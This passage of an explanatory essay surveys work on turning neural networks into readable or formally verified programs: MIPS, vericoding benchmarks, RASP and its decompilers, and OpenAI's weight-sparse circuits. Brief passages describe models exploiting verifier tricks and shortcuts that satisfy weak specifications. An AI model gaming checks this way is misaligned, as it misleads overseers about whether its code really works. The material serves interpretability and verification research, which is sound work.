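4. Label the groups with bits or integers. If there are $2^b$ groups, MIPS tries every way of assigning them to strings of $b$ bits and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. If the states form a regular grid, or lattice, it works out the spacing. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so these states stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2.
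5. Replace $f$ and $g$ with formulas. Both are now lookup tables of bits or integers, and symbolic regression finds a short formula for each. For integers, MIPS tries a linear formula and then searches expressions of up to six symbols.
6. Insert the formulas into a Python template that loops over the inputs.

Normalizing makes the resulting program much tidier. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has read, the normalized program passes the numbers along through five variables and outputs their sum. Without normalization, one of the five update rules was $b-c-d-e+x+480$.

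### The binary adder

One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading a bit of each at every step, starting from the ones. The 10,000 states that Michaud and colleagues recorded fell into four tight groups, which MIPS labelled with two bits. In the extracted program, one of these is the output and the other is the carry. The program has two rules:

- The output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the carry and the two input bits) are 1.
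- The new carry is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1.

Here is the program adding 6 (0110 in binary) and 3 (0011):

| Place | Bit of 6 | Bit of 3 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from the eights place down to the ones, is 1001, or 9. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder. It is the addition children learn at school, done in base 2. Nobody gave the network or MIPS the rule for carrying.

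Many of the other programs are correct but odd. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts every input, and outputs 884 minus the result. The one for checking whether two bits are both 1, which Python can do with a one-word operator, keeps two bits of memory that the task doesn't need and updates one of them using a condition with six clauses. These programs carry over arbitrary details of how the network's states were arranged or how MIPS numbered them. A reader can work out what such a program does in a few minutes, but these details would be a serious obstacle in a program with a hundred variables instead of two.

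Michaud and colleagues then proved the adder correct. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against conditions written in the code. The main condition was that the output must equal Dafny's own sum of two ten-bit numbers. To help the verifier, they wrote a loop invariant, a statement that must hold on every pass through the loop. It defines the carry using only the previous place. The carry is 1 if either input bit there was 1, unless exactly one of them was 1 and the output bit was also 1, in which case no carry had come in, so none goes out. Dafny confirmed that each pass preserves the invariant and that the main condition follows.

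The researchers described the result as covering any binary numbers, and Tegmark told an audience the same, but the published proof covers only ten-bit inputs. A laptop could test all $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, pairs of these in seconds. A proof for every length is certainly possible for such a simple algorithm, so the limit is in the demonstration rather than the idea. The proof also applies only to the extracted program. The evidence that the program matches the network comes from testing, though this hardly matters under the original plan, because the program would replace the network.

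### What MIPS solved and where it failed

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks, in which a network turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of them. They also showed examples of each task to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, and gave it three tries to work out the rule and write the code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, including the binary adder and three simulations of moving bodies, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed. Neither solved the remaining 19. The two methods had different strengths, but these results date from January 2024 and show little about how MIPS would compare with current models.

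The choice of the 62 tasks also favoured MIPS. Michaud and colleagues wanted to test extraction, not learning, so they dropped every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy. MIPS therefore succeeded on about half of the networks that scored 100% on a test batch. It had no way to describe a network that is right 98% of the time, and most useful networks make mistakes.

Even among these networks, there were two main causes of failure. One was noise. In a network that compares the absolute values of successive numbers, the states didn't quite form a grid, so MIPS put a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person could guess the intended formula from the table and ignore the errors, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every entry, and there wasn't one. The other cause was continuous computation. MIPS assumes that a network has a finite set of states, but networks that find the most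 frequent number in a list store information in quantities that vary smoothly, so there are no separate groups to label. Michaud and colleagues suggested adding floating-point variables to handle such cases.

MIPS failed on some tasks that were surprisingly similar to ones it solved. It extracted addition in base 2 but failed in every base from 3 to 7, and it couldn't extract a program for finding the largest number seen so far, a task that takes one line of Python.

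The networks were tiny, with sixteen tasks needing a state of only one number and the largest needing 81. Some steps would be impractical on much larger networks. Two bits can label four groups of states in 24 ways, three bits can label eight groups in 40,320 ways, and four bits can label sixteen groups in about 21 trillion ways. A better search could avoid trying them all. The method also assumes that the states form a few clean groups or a grid. That assumption is harder to fix, and it fits language models poorly because they represent many features in overlapping directions.

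### Letting the model write the code

*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), a second talk under the same title, emphasized the other way of getting the code, which is to have an AI write it. By then language models had become good programmers. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave the approach its name. In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and a language model writes both a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets it. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a person describes the program in ordinary language and hopes that the result works.

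One task in the benchmark is close to the problem that MIPS solved. The specification requires a function that takes two bit strings of any length and returns a bit string whose numeric value is the sum of theirs. It doesn't mention carrying. The model has to choose a method, write it, and prove that it works for every pair of strings.

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, so a model mainly has to supply hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model must guide the proof step by step. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. A script rejected known tricks, such as telling the verifier to assume something false, which would let it prove anything.

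| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The figures Tegmark quoted, 82%, 44% and 27%, are from the last column, so no single model had reached them. The programs were also short, typically under 100 lines. On the 62 tasks about arithmetic with long numbers, including the adder, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

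Proving that existing code is correct is easier, and progress on it had been fast. DafnyBench is a set of 782 programs that need only their proof hints filled in. The best result on it rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1, and to 96% for all the models combined.

### Results in 2026

Newer scores range from about 8% to over 90%, mostly because the tests differ so much in difficulty. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argued that easy tasks had inflated earlier rates, and tested models on 77 textbook algorithms with equivalent specifications in all three languages. Many of these algorithms, such as keeping a search tree balanced, require a proof about a whole data structure instead of one operation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

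On simpler problems, agents that can search proof libraries and run the checker repeatedly can write programs and prove them correct in nearly all cases where the specification is sound. CLEVER is a set of 161 beginner-level programming problems in Lean. A model must write the specification from a description in English, show that it is equivalent to a reference specification, then write the program and prove it correct. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that an agent could complete 59, and that most of the remaining failures were caused by errors in the benchmark. When they excluded the problems with faulty reference specifications, the best agent wrote and proved a correct program for 92.3% of the rest. Bursuc's nine models had together managed 8.1%, but they had far fewer attempts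 and were tested on the full set, including the problems with faulty specifications.

Whole software projects are harder still, since a change to one file can break the proofs in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real projects into Lean exercises with 2,705 specifications. An agent had to write all the missing functions and prove every specification. The best agent finished 27 projects, but on the hardest it proved no specifications. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of shared intermediate results.

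In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem took on the easier task of verifying existing code, at a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program converted each library's existing automated tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would trigger a failure. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 machine instructions. No person will ever read them, which isn't necessary if the checker is reliable.

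Coding and proof, which Tegmark and Omohundro called the hard steps in 2023, are therefore becoming routine for small programs and feasible for some large ones. This is very good for software security, but it doesn't make neural networks readable.

### The network that wrote the code

When MIPS extracts an adder, the program describes what one particular network learned. The proof for a verified adder written by GPT-5 shows that the adder works, but not how GPT-5 itself adds numbers or anything else it has learned. GPT-5 may have seen hundreds of adders in its training data. Vericoding is therefore not conversion, so fidelity doesn't apply to it.

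Tegmark hopes the gap will close as networks become more intelligent, because he conjectures that a larger share of their knowledge can then be extracted. Cats can't code, people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs, and a system near superintelligence might be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it as verified code. The dependence on intelligence that was a worry in 2023 would then be a reason for hope, because the most powerful systems would be the easiest to convert.

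The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Cats and people are only two cases, and neither the talk nor the benchmark measures how much of a network's knowledge ends up in code. Rising vericoding scores show that models can write more verified programs, but models also know more overall, so the extractable share could be growing, steady or shrinking. People are a discouraging example in one respect, because someone can recognise a friend's face instantly without knowing how to write a program that does it. Even if the conjecture is true, the method would work best only after developers had built the systems it was meant to make safe.

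A network that nobody understands would be less of a problem if it only wrote verified programs. Tegmark compares such a network to a brilliant engineer who invents a way to fly a rocket. People would ask for the code and check it rather than let the engineer fly the rocket. But companies deploy their networks directly, as assistants and agents that talk to people and take actions on computers. A library of verified programs constrains those networks only if every important action has to pass through it.

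### Where the specification runs out

A proof covers only what the specification states. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems from programming contests, which limit a program's running time and memory. Only six of the solutions passed the contest's own tests when compiled and run. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory, because the specifications required correct answers but not fast ones. Zhao and colleagues saw models take similar shortcuts. A model asked for a method of tracking which items belong to the same group could leave out the refinement that makes the method fast and still satisfy the verifier.

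Specifications are also often wrong. Sosso and colleagues found errors in the reference specifications for 80 of CLEVER's 161 problems, and the benchmark's creators accepted all the findings. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. These were small, well-understood problems, and experts had written or reviewed many of the specifications. Errors in a specification for a power grid or a medical system would be harder to spot and would do more harm. Specification now looks like the weakest step in the plan, and it is the one Tegmark and Omohundro want people to control.

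For much of what people want from AI, no formal specification exists. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as not driving humanity extinct, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as making it impossible to access a computer without valid credentials. That is sensible and would prevent a lot of harm, but people mostly use neural networks for tasks that nobody knew how to specify, which is why developers trained a network on examples instead of writing a program. A verifier can prove that a translation program never crashes, but to prove that its Finnish is correct, somebody would first have to define correct Finnish in formal logic.

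## Translating transformers into programs

The Python programs that MIPS extracts loop over their inputs and update a few variables at each step, much as a recurrent network does. A transformer instead processes all positions in parallel, so a program that describes it compactly needs different basic operations. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP, a small language with suitable operations. The same three researchers had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks.

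### The RASP language

A RASP program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. Each variable holds one value for every position, such as the token there. Three operations create new variables, and each corresponds to part of a transformer:

- Select compares positions. It takes one variable as the query, another as the key, and a condition. For each position, it marks the positions whose keys meet the condition. In a transformer, the queries and keys of an attention head do this job.
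- Aggregate averages a third variable over the marked positions, as an attention head does with its values.
- Element-wise operations apply one function at every position separately, as an MLP layer does.

Suppose the task is to find the most frequent character in "banana". The program first writes each character as a column with a single 1:

| | b | a | n | a | n | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
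| Is it a? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is it b? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it n? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The select step uses a condition that is always true, so it marks all six positions. The aggregate step averages each row, which gives 3/6 for "a", 1/6 for "b" and 2/6 for "n". An element-wise step then returns the character with the largest share, which is "a". The same program works on strings of any length.

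A RASP program also indicates how many layers and attention heads a transformer needs to run it. This one needs a single layer with a single head. In the *Thinking Like Transformers* experiments, such estimates helped predict how many layers and heads trained transformers needed for a task.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into the weights of working transformers. This is the reverse of converting a network into a program, but it helps researchers test interpretability methods because they know exactly which algorithm the compiled network runs. Several groups have tried to recover the original programs from Tracr's networks. This is easier than converting a trained network because Tracr, unlike ordinary training, lays out the weights to mirror a program.

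### Training transformers that convert to Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided the problem by restricting the transformer before training, so that whatever it learned would correspond to code. They imposed four main constraints:

1. Every component writes its output to its own slot. In an ordinary residual stream these outputs overlap, but here each one stays separate and can have a name, like a variable in a program.
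2. Each attention head reads exactly one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.
3. Attention follows a rule. For each possible value of the query, the head has one matching value of the key, and it attends only to the nearest position with that value. If there is no match, it attends to the first token.
4. Each MLP works as a lookup table. In most of the experiments it reads two variables and outputs one. If each variable has eight possible values, a table of 64 rows describes the MLP completely.

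These are all-or-nothing choices, but training works by making tiny adjustments. Friedman and colleagues therefore gave every option a probability and adjusted the probabilities. During training, the network runs on random blends of the options, which get closer and closer to definite choices. At the end, they set each choice to its most probable option, and a script prints the network as Python code that behaves identically to the finished network. Restricting the network to these choices may, however, make it worse at its task.

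In one toy task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network must output the number that followed that letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. A network with two attention heads got every test example right. The first head copies the preceding token to each position. At the final "a", the second head attends to the number whose preceding token was "a". Researchers had already found pairs of heads that work this way in ordinary language models, and call them induction heads.

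Friedman and colleagues then tested the restricted networks on seven algorithmic tasks, with sequences of at most eight tokens, or 16 for two tasks about brackets. Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks, 98.4% on a sixth, and 75.7% on the seventh, which was to list the letters of a string in order of frequency. Accuracy fell sharply with longer sequences and larger alphabets. In the hardest setting, the restricted networks were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than standard transformers.

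The restrictions don't explain most of this loss. For many of the tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfectly accurate program within the restrictions, but training failed to find one.

The programs that training did find are also odd. One that sorts strings with over 99% accuracy runs to about 300 lines. If the string contains a 1, one of its heads makes a 1 more likely in the first two places of the answer, and if the string contains a 4, the head makes a 4 more likely in the third to sixth. These are reasonable guesses for strings of eight tokens, but they would be useless for strings of eighty. A person can write a sorting program in RASP that needs only two layers and one head. Each line of the learned program is easy to read, but together the lines form a large set of rules of thumb that is hard to recognise as sorting.

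The method also worked on a small language task, labelling the people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The restricted network had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms) of 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer of similar size and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. The code sorts words into classes, one of which contains prepositions such as "at" and "In". A word that follows one of these prepositions is more likely to be labelled a place.

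### Shorter programs and arithmetic

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed how the choices are learned. Late in training, their version pushes weak options to exactly zero. It also lets an attention head blend its rule with a graded score when the rule is uncertain, and adds positional information to the heads that do counting. They retrained the 2023 design for comparison.

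| Task | Friedman and colleagues, best result | 2023 design, retrained | Lai-Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 99.7%, 859 lines | 100.0%, 779 lines |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100.0%, 945 lines | 99.9%, 895 lines |
| Count the letters that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 66.8%, 586 lines | 91.8%, 513 lines |
| List letters by frequency | 75.7% | 76.4%, 1,334 lines | 80.8%, 894 lines |

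The largest gain, from 66.8% to 91.8%, mostly reflects a poor result for the retrained design, since Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.4% on the same task. The shorter programs are a clearer improvement. For a task that sorts questions by type, the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. But a blended attention rule is harder to follow than a plain one, so the line counts overstate the gain in readability. Longer inputs were still a problem. Accuracy on reversing a string fell to 59% with an alphabet of 16 letters and strings up to 16 letters long.

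*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a restricted transformer for arithmetic in which every variable is a single number. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP typically combines two numbers. After training, statistical tests identify what each head copies, such as the previous number or the largest of the last few, and symbolic regression finds a formula for each MLP. One network learned to report whether two successive bits differ. Its extracted code has many constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

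The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks from the MIPS benchmark, compared with 21 for MIPS. They failed on the same three tasks as MIPS, and the binary adder was right only 99% of the time. Unlike MIPS, the new design can represent quantities that vary smoothly, such as the height of a falling object. But each step combines so little information that a task involving a whole sequence may need more layers as the sequence grows.

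### An exact translation of an ordinary transformer

All of these networks need a special design and a new training run. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start from small transformers with the standard GPT-2 design and standard training. They translate the whole network into a program that behaves identically, then cut the program down.

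Their language, D-RASP, is a dialect of RASP with graded selection. The `select` operation scores every pair of positions, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with a softmax, as real attention does. The `project` operation turns a variable into scores for the next token.

The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the start, the vector at position $i$ is

$$x_i = E\,t_i + P\,p_i$$

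where $t_i$ is a column with a single 1 that identifies the token, $p_i$ does the same for the position, and the matrices $E$ and $P$ hold the embeddings. An attention head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ scores the match between positions $i$ and $j$ as $x_i^\top Q^\top K x_j$. Substituting the sum for both vectors splits this score into four parts:

$$t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j \;+\; t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j \;+\; p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j \;+\; p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j$$

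Each bracket is a table that anyone with the weights can calculate. The first has a row and a column for every token, and shows how strongly the head attends from one token to another. The last does the same for positions. The formula no longer includes the network's internal dimensions, which number up to 256 in these experiments and mean nothing to a reader.

In the program, the head then produces two new variables: an average of the tokens it attends to and an average of the positions. Heads in the next layer can average these in turn, so the program needs a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. If a layer starts with $n$ variables and has $H$ heads, each head adds $n$ more and the MLP adds one, for a total of

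$$n + Hn + 1 = (1+H)\,n + 1$$

With four heads, the two initial variables become 11 after one layer, then 56, 281 and 1,406 after the next three. The number of lines grows faster, because each head needs a select line for every pair of variables. The fourth layer alone has $4 \times 281^2 = 315{,}844$ select lines, out of 331,700 lines in the full program.

Huang and colleagues give a much larger figure, 16,201,616 lines, for a network of this shape. They count the lines in a version that replaces each MLP with single-input functions, because these are easier to read. The replacement multiplies the number of variables by ten at every layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers.

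The translation is exact only if layer normalization is linear, which it normally isn't, because it divides each vector by its spread. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing the spread with a fixed constant has almost no effect on the output. Normalization then becomes a matrix, which they can fold into the others. The assumption is plausible, because other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work with fixed constants and lost little performance. Huang and colleagues, however, leave the network as it is and only look for the constants that best preserve its behaviour, and for some networks no constants work.

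### From 16 million lines to three

Most routes through a trained network do nothing useful. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to keep the program's output close to the network's while closing as many gates as possible. Where a gate closes, a constant replaces the missing input. The full program would be too long to handle, so they prune groups of lines first and write out the details only for what remains.

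They then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library. A table might become "the key equals the query", and a function might become "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits a table, the software looks for a version made mostly of zeros and whole numbers. A person has to inspect whatever remains.

Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different settings and pick the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. An input counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network on every token the network was trained to predict, so a single wrong token in a long answer is a failure. But agreement on outputs doesn't prove that the program and the network use the same method. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*,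 built transformers from six different RASP programs for one task, and all were at least 96% accurate.

The 16,201,616-line program for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines. The first averages all the tokens with equal weight, the second uses each token's share as its score, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, as in the "banana" example above. A one-layer network, whose translation started at 56 lines, led to an equivalent program, so the larger network had learned nothing more complicated despite having four times as many layers.

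### Copying, sorting and matching brackets

Another network learned to copy a list in which no item occurs twice. Given a start marker, the items 7, 4 and 9, and a separator, it must write 7, 4, 9 and an end marker. The extracted program first labels every position with the token before it:

| Token | start | 7 | 4 | 9 | separator | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it | none | start | 7 | 4 | 9 | separator |

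The network has just output the second 7 and must now produce the next item. The program searches for a position labelled 7, finds the 4, and outputs it. A special rule supplies the first item, and a constant favours the end marker when no other token scores highly. This mechanism is an induction head, and all of its tables came from the library. Theorists had predicted that transformers would copy lists this way, and Huang and colleagues confirmed it automatically, without anyone guessing what to look for.

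The sorting program is also short. At each step, it attends most strongly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one just written, and keeps only the strongest candidate. It works for the longest lists tested, unlike the 300 lines of rules of thumb that Friedman and colleagues found. The two line counts aren't comparable, though, because a line of D-RASP can contain a whole table. With 150 possible numbers, the table in the sorting program has at least 22,500 entries. The table is readable because its entries follow a simple pattern that a person can see when they are plotted as an image.

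The program for brackets decides which symbols may come next in a string of opening brackets ("a") and closing brackets ("b") nested at most four deep. The task seems to need counts and attention can only take averages, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share of the average can serve as a unit. After "aab", the average covers four tokens, with shares of 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The lead of "a" over "b" is 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is open. The program allows another "a" while the lead is under four units, allows a "b" while it is above zero, and lets the string end only when it is zero.

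### Longer inputs and readable programs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that transformers achieve length generalization, meaning they handle inputs longer than any they saw in training, on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. This is plausible because a RASP program works at any length, while a rule such as "put a 4 in the third to sixth place" doesn't. But even if a short program exists for a task, the network may not have learned it. Huang and colleagues could check this directly by looking for the program inside the network.

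They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The results for the best network on each task were:

| Kind of task | Handled longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Converted to a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures, on parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols, are weaker evidence than they look. The addition network got only half its answers right even on short inputs, and the parity network got 94%, so there may have been no correct method to extract.

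Comparing networks trained on the same task is a better test. A two-layer network that copied lists of up to 50 items perfectly also copied longer ones with 99% accuracy, and it converted into a program. A four-layer network also copied the short lists perfectly but had zero accuracy on inputs of more than 100 tokens, and it didn't convert. Saved copies of the two-layer network from earlier in training didn't convert either, including one that was 99.9% accurate on short lists and 81% accurate on the longest.

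Networks that generalize can usually be converted into programs, but the two don't always go together. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks, each from different random starting weights, for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. For finding the most frequent character, all ten generalized and all ten led to the same program. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalized but only seven could be converted. For a task that interleaves three separate majority votes, none of the ten generalized, yet two could be converted.

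Some networks might fail to convert because the program has to match their mistakes. On inputs outside the lengths it was trained on, a network's output may be too irregular for any short program to reproduce. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and looked for programs that matched them only on the short inputs. Three networks then converted, but the other three still didn't, so those three used complicated methods even where their answers were right.

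The most awkward cases are the five formal languages whose networks generalized but could not be converted. One is the set of binary strings that never contain three 0s in a row, and another is "abab" repeated any number of times. A finite automaton can express either rule with a few states, and the networks were 100% accurate at every length tested. Conversion failed because no constant could replace the spread in their layer normalization. For brackets, conversion succeeded at maximum depths of two, four and twelve but failed at three, so the obstacle seems to be what a particular network happened to learn rather than the language.

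All the failures in the table occurred at the normalization step. That leaves open whether these networks had no simple method or had one that D-RASP can't express. When Huang and colleagues pruned the failed networks but left normalization intact, most still needed a large share of their connections. This supports the view that these networks are more complex, although some may have a short description in a language other than D-RASP.

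Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a discovery about transformers, because a network that never learned a general rule has no short program to find. That is a fair scientific conclusion, but the failures limit the method's use for safety. The method usually produces nothing for networks that behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, which are the networks people most need to understand.

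### Programs inside language models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model can be written as a short RASP program, because its training data contain so much varied grammar and world knowledge. They find it more plausible that a model contains small programs for particular tasks, since induction heads occur in real language models, but they haven't tested this. Their method also assumes GPT-2's position embeddings, which many newer models don't use.

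In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of where an attention head attends and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, at a cost of about $150. With the best available program for each head, the predicted and actual patterns overlapped by an average of 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in a Llama model with about 3 billion weights.

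The largest model had the best scores, but that may not mean the method scales well. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, so the programs seem to capture common patterns more than what each particular head does. Many of the heads mostly attend to the first token.

Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs in place of the real attention patterns. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, deleting those heads did about as little damage as replacing them, so most of them can't have contributed much to the model's predictions. The programs were clearly better than deletion only when the researchers replaced more heads.

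These programs also describe only where each head attends. The information the head moves from there, and everything in the MLP layers, is still ordinary weights and activations. Someone who read all 1,664 programs would know roughly which words each head draws on, but not what the model does with them.

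## Language models trained with almost all weights set to zero

In ordinary language models, called dense models, nearly all weights are nonzero, and each neuron connects to thousands of others, too many for a person to follow. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers they had trained with nearly every weight at exactly zero. Each neuron in these weight-sparse models has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

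Having few connections also discourages superposition. A network with only one nonzero weight per feature couldn't form the pentagon that stored five features in two numbers, because at least four of those features need nonzero weights on both numbers. Spreading a concept over many neurons in a language model also takes many nonzero weights, and a sparse model has few.

The sparse dictionaries used to explain a model's activations are sparse in a different sense. Each feature is active on only a few inputs but may still interact with most of the others. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argued that setting weights to zero is a straightforward way to ensure that the interactions are sparse too. The drawback is "a terrible cost" in training.

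### Choosing which weights to keep

Most of the models used the GPT-2 design with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels. They learned from Python code that versions of GPT-4 had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each training step works like this:

1. Update every weight in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, choosing those furthest from zero, and reset the rest to zero.
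3. Reduce that share a little before the next step. It starts at 100% and usually reaches its target halfway through training. In the sparsest models the target is about 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, and only two can be nonzero. They start at 0.90, 0.05, 0 and 0, and an update changes them to 0.88, 0.04, −0.06 and 0.01. The first and third now have the largest magnitudes, so training keeps them and sets the others to zero. The third connection has replaced the second. Training worked substantially better when the network started dense and weights were removed gradually.

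Gao and colleagues also limited activations, though less strictly than weights, allowing only a quarter of them to be nonzero in most parts of the network. They left one component dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but it is easy to read because every entry means the same kind of thing. It also means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

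### Cutting the model down to one task

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read all at once, so the researchers wrote 20 small tasks and looked for the part of the model that performs each one. Each task is a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set or `+=` if it holds a string, and only an earlier line shows which it holds.

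To find a circuit, the researchers attach a switch to every node. A node is a single neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current input. An optimiser then adjusts the switches to lower both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. Because a switch is either on or off, it has no gradient to follow, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

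The result is the smallest circuit the program can find that reaches a chosen loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The search is sensitive to its settings, so Gao and colleagues ran it 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

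### Closing a quotation mark

The cleanest circuit predicts how to close a string such as `print("hello`. The tokenizer treats the opening parenthesis and quotation mark as one token, so the model has to determine whether the string opened with `("` or `('`.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to `("` and another to `('`.
2. Both neurons raise one residual channel, which therefore marks an opening quotation mark of either kind. They push a second channel in opposite directions, up for a double mark and down for a single one.
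3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query is effectively constant, so it attends to the opening mark, wherever that is, and copies the type.
4. A positive value makes the model predict `")` and a negative value makes it predict `')`.

In RASP terms, the head selects the opening quotation mark and aggregates its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs the task almost perfectly. Unlike the Python functions Claude wrote for attention heads, this description also covers the information the head moves.

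The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. With so few connections, a researcher might be able to find the circuit by tracing them, without knowing the task in advance. At least one node also has the same meaning outside the task. Across the training data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose that node as a good example and say others are less tidy.

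### Counting brackets, and a prediction that came true

Python lists use square brackets, so a list inside another list needs two brackets to close both. After `[5, 3` the model should predict `]`, and after `[[5, 3` it should predict `]]`. In the circuit for this task, the embedding of an opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head with almost no query attends evenly to all the tokens so far, which averages the detector's output over them. A second head compares this average with a fixed threshold to choose between `]` and `]]`.

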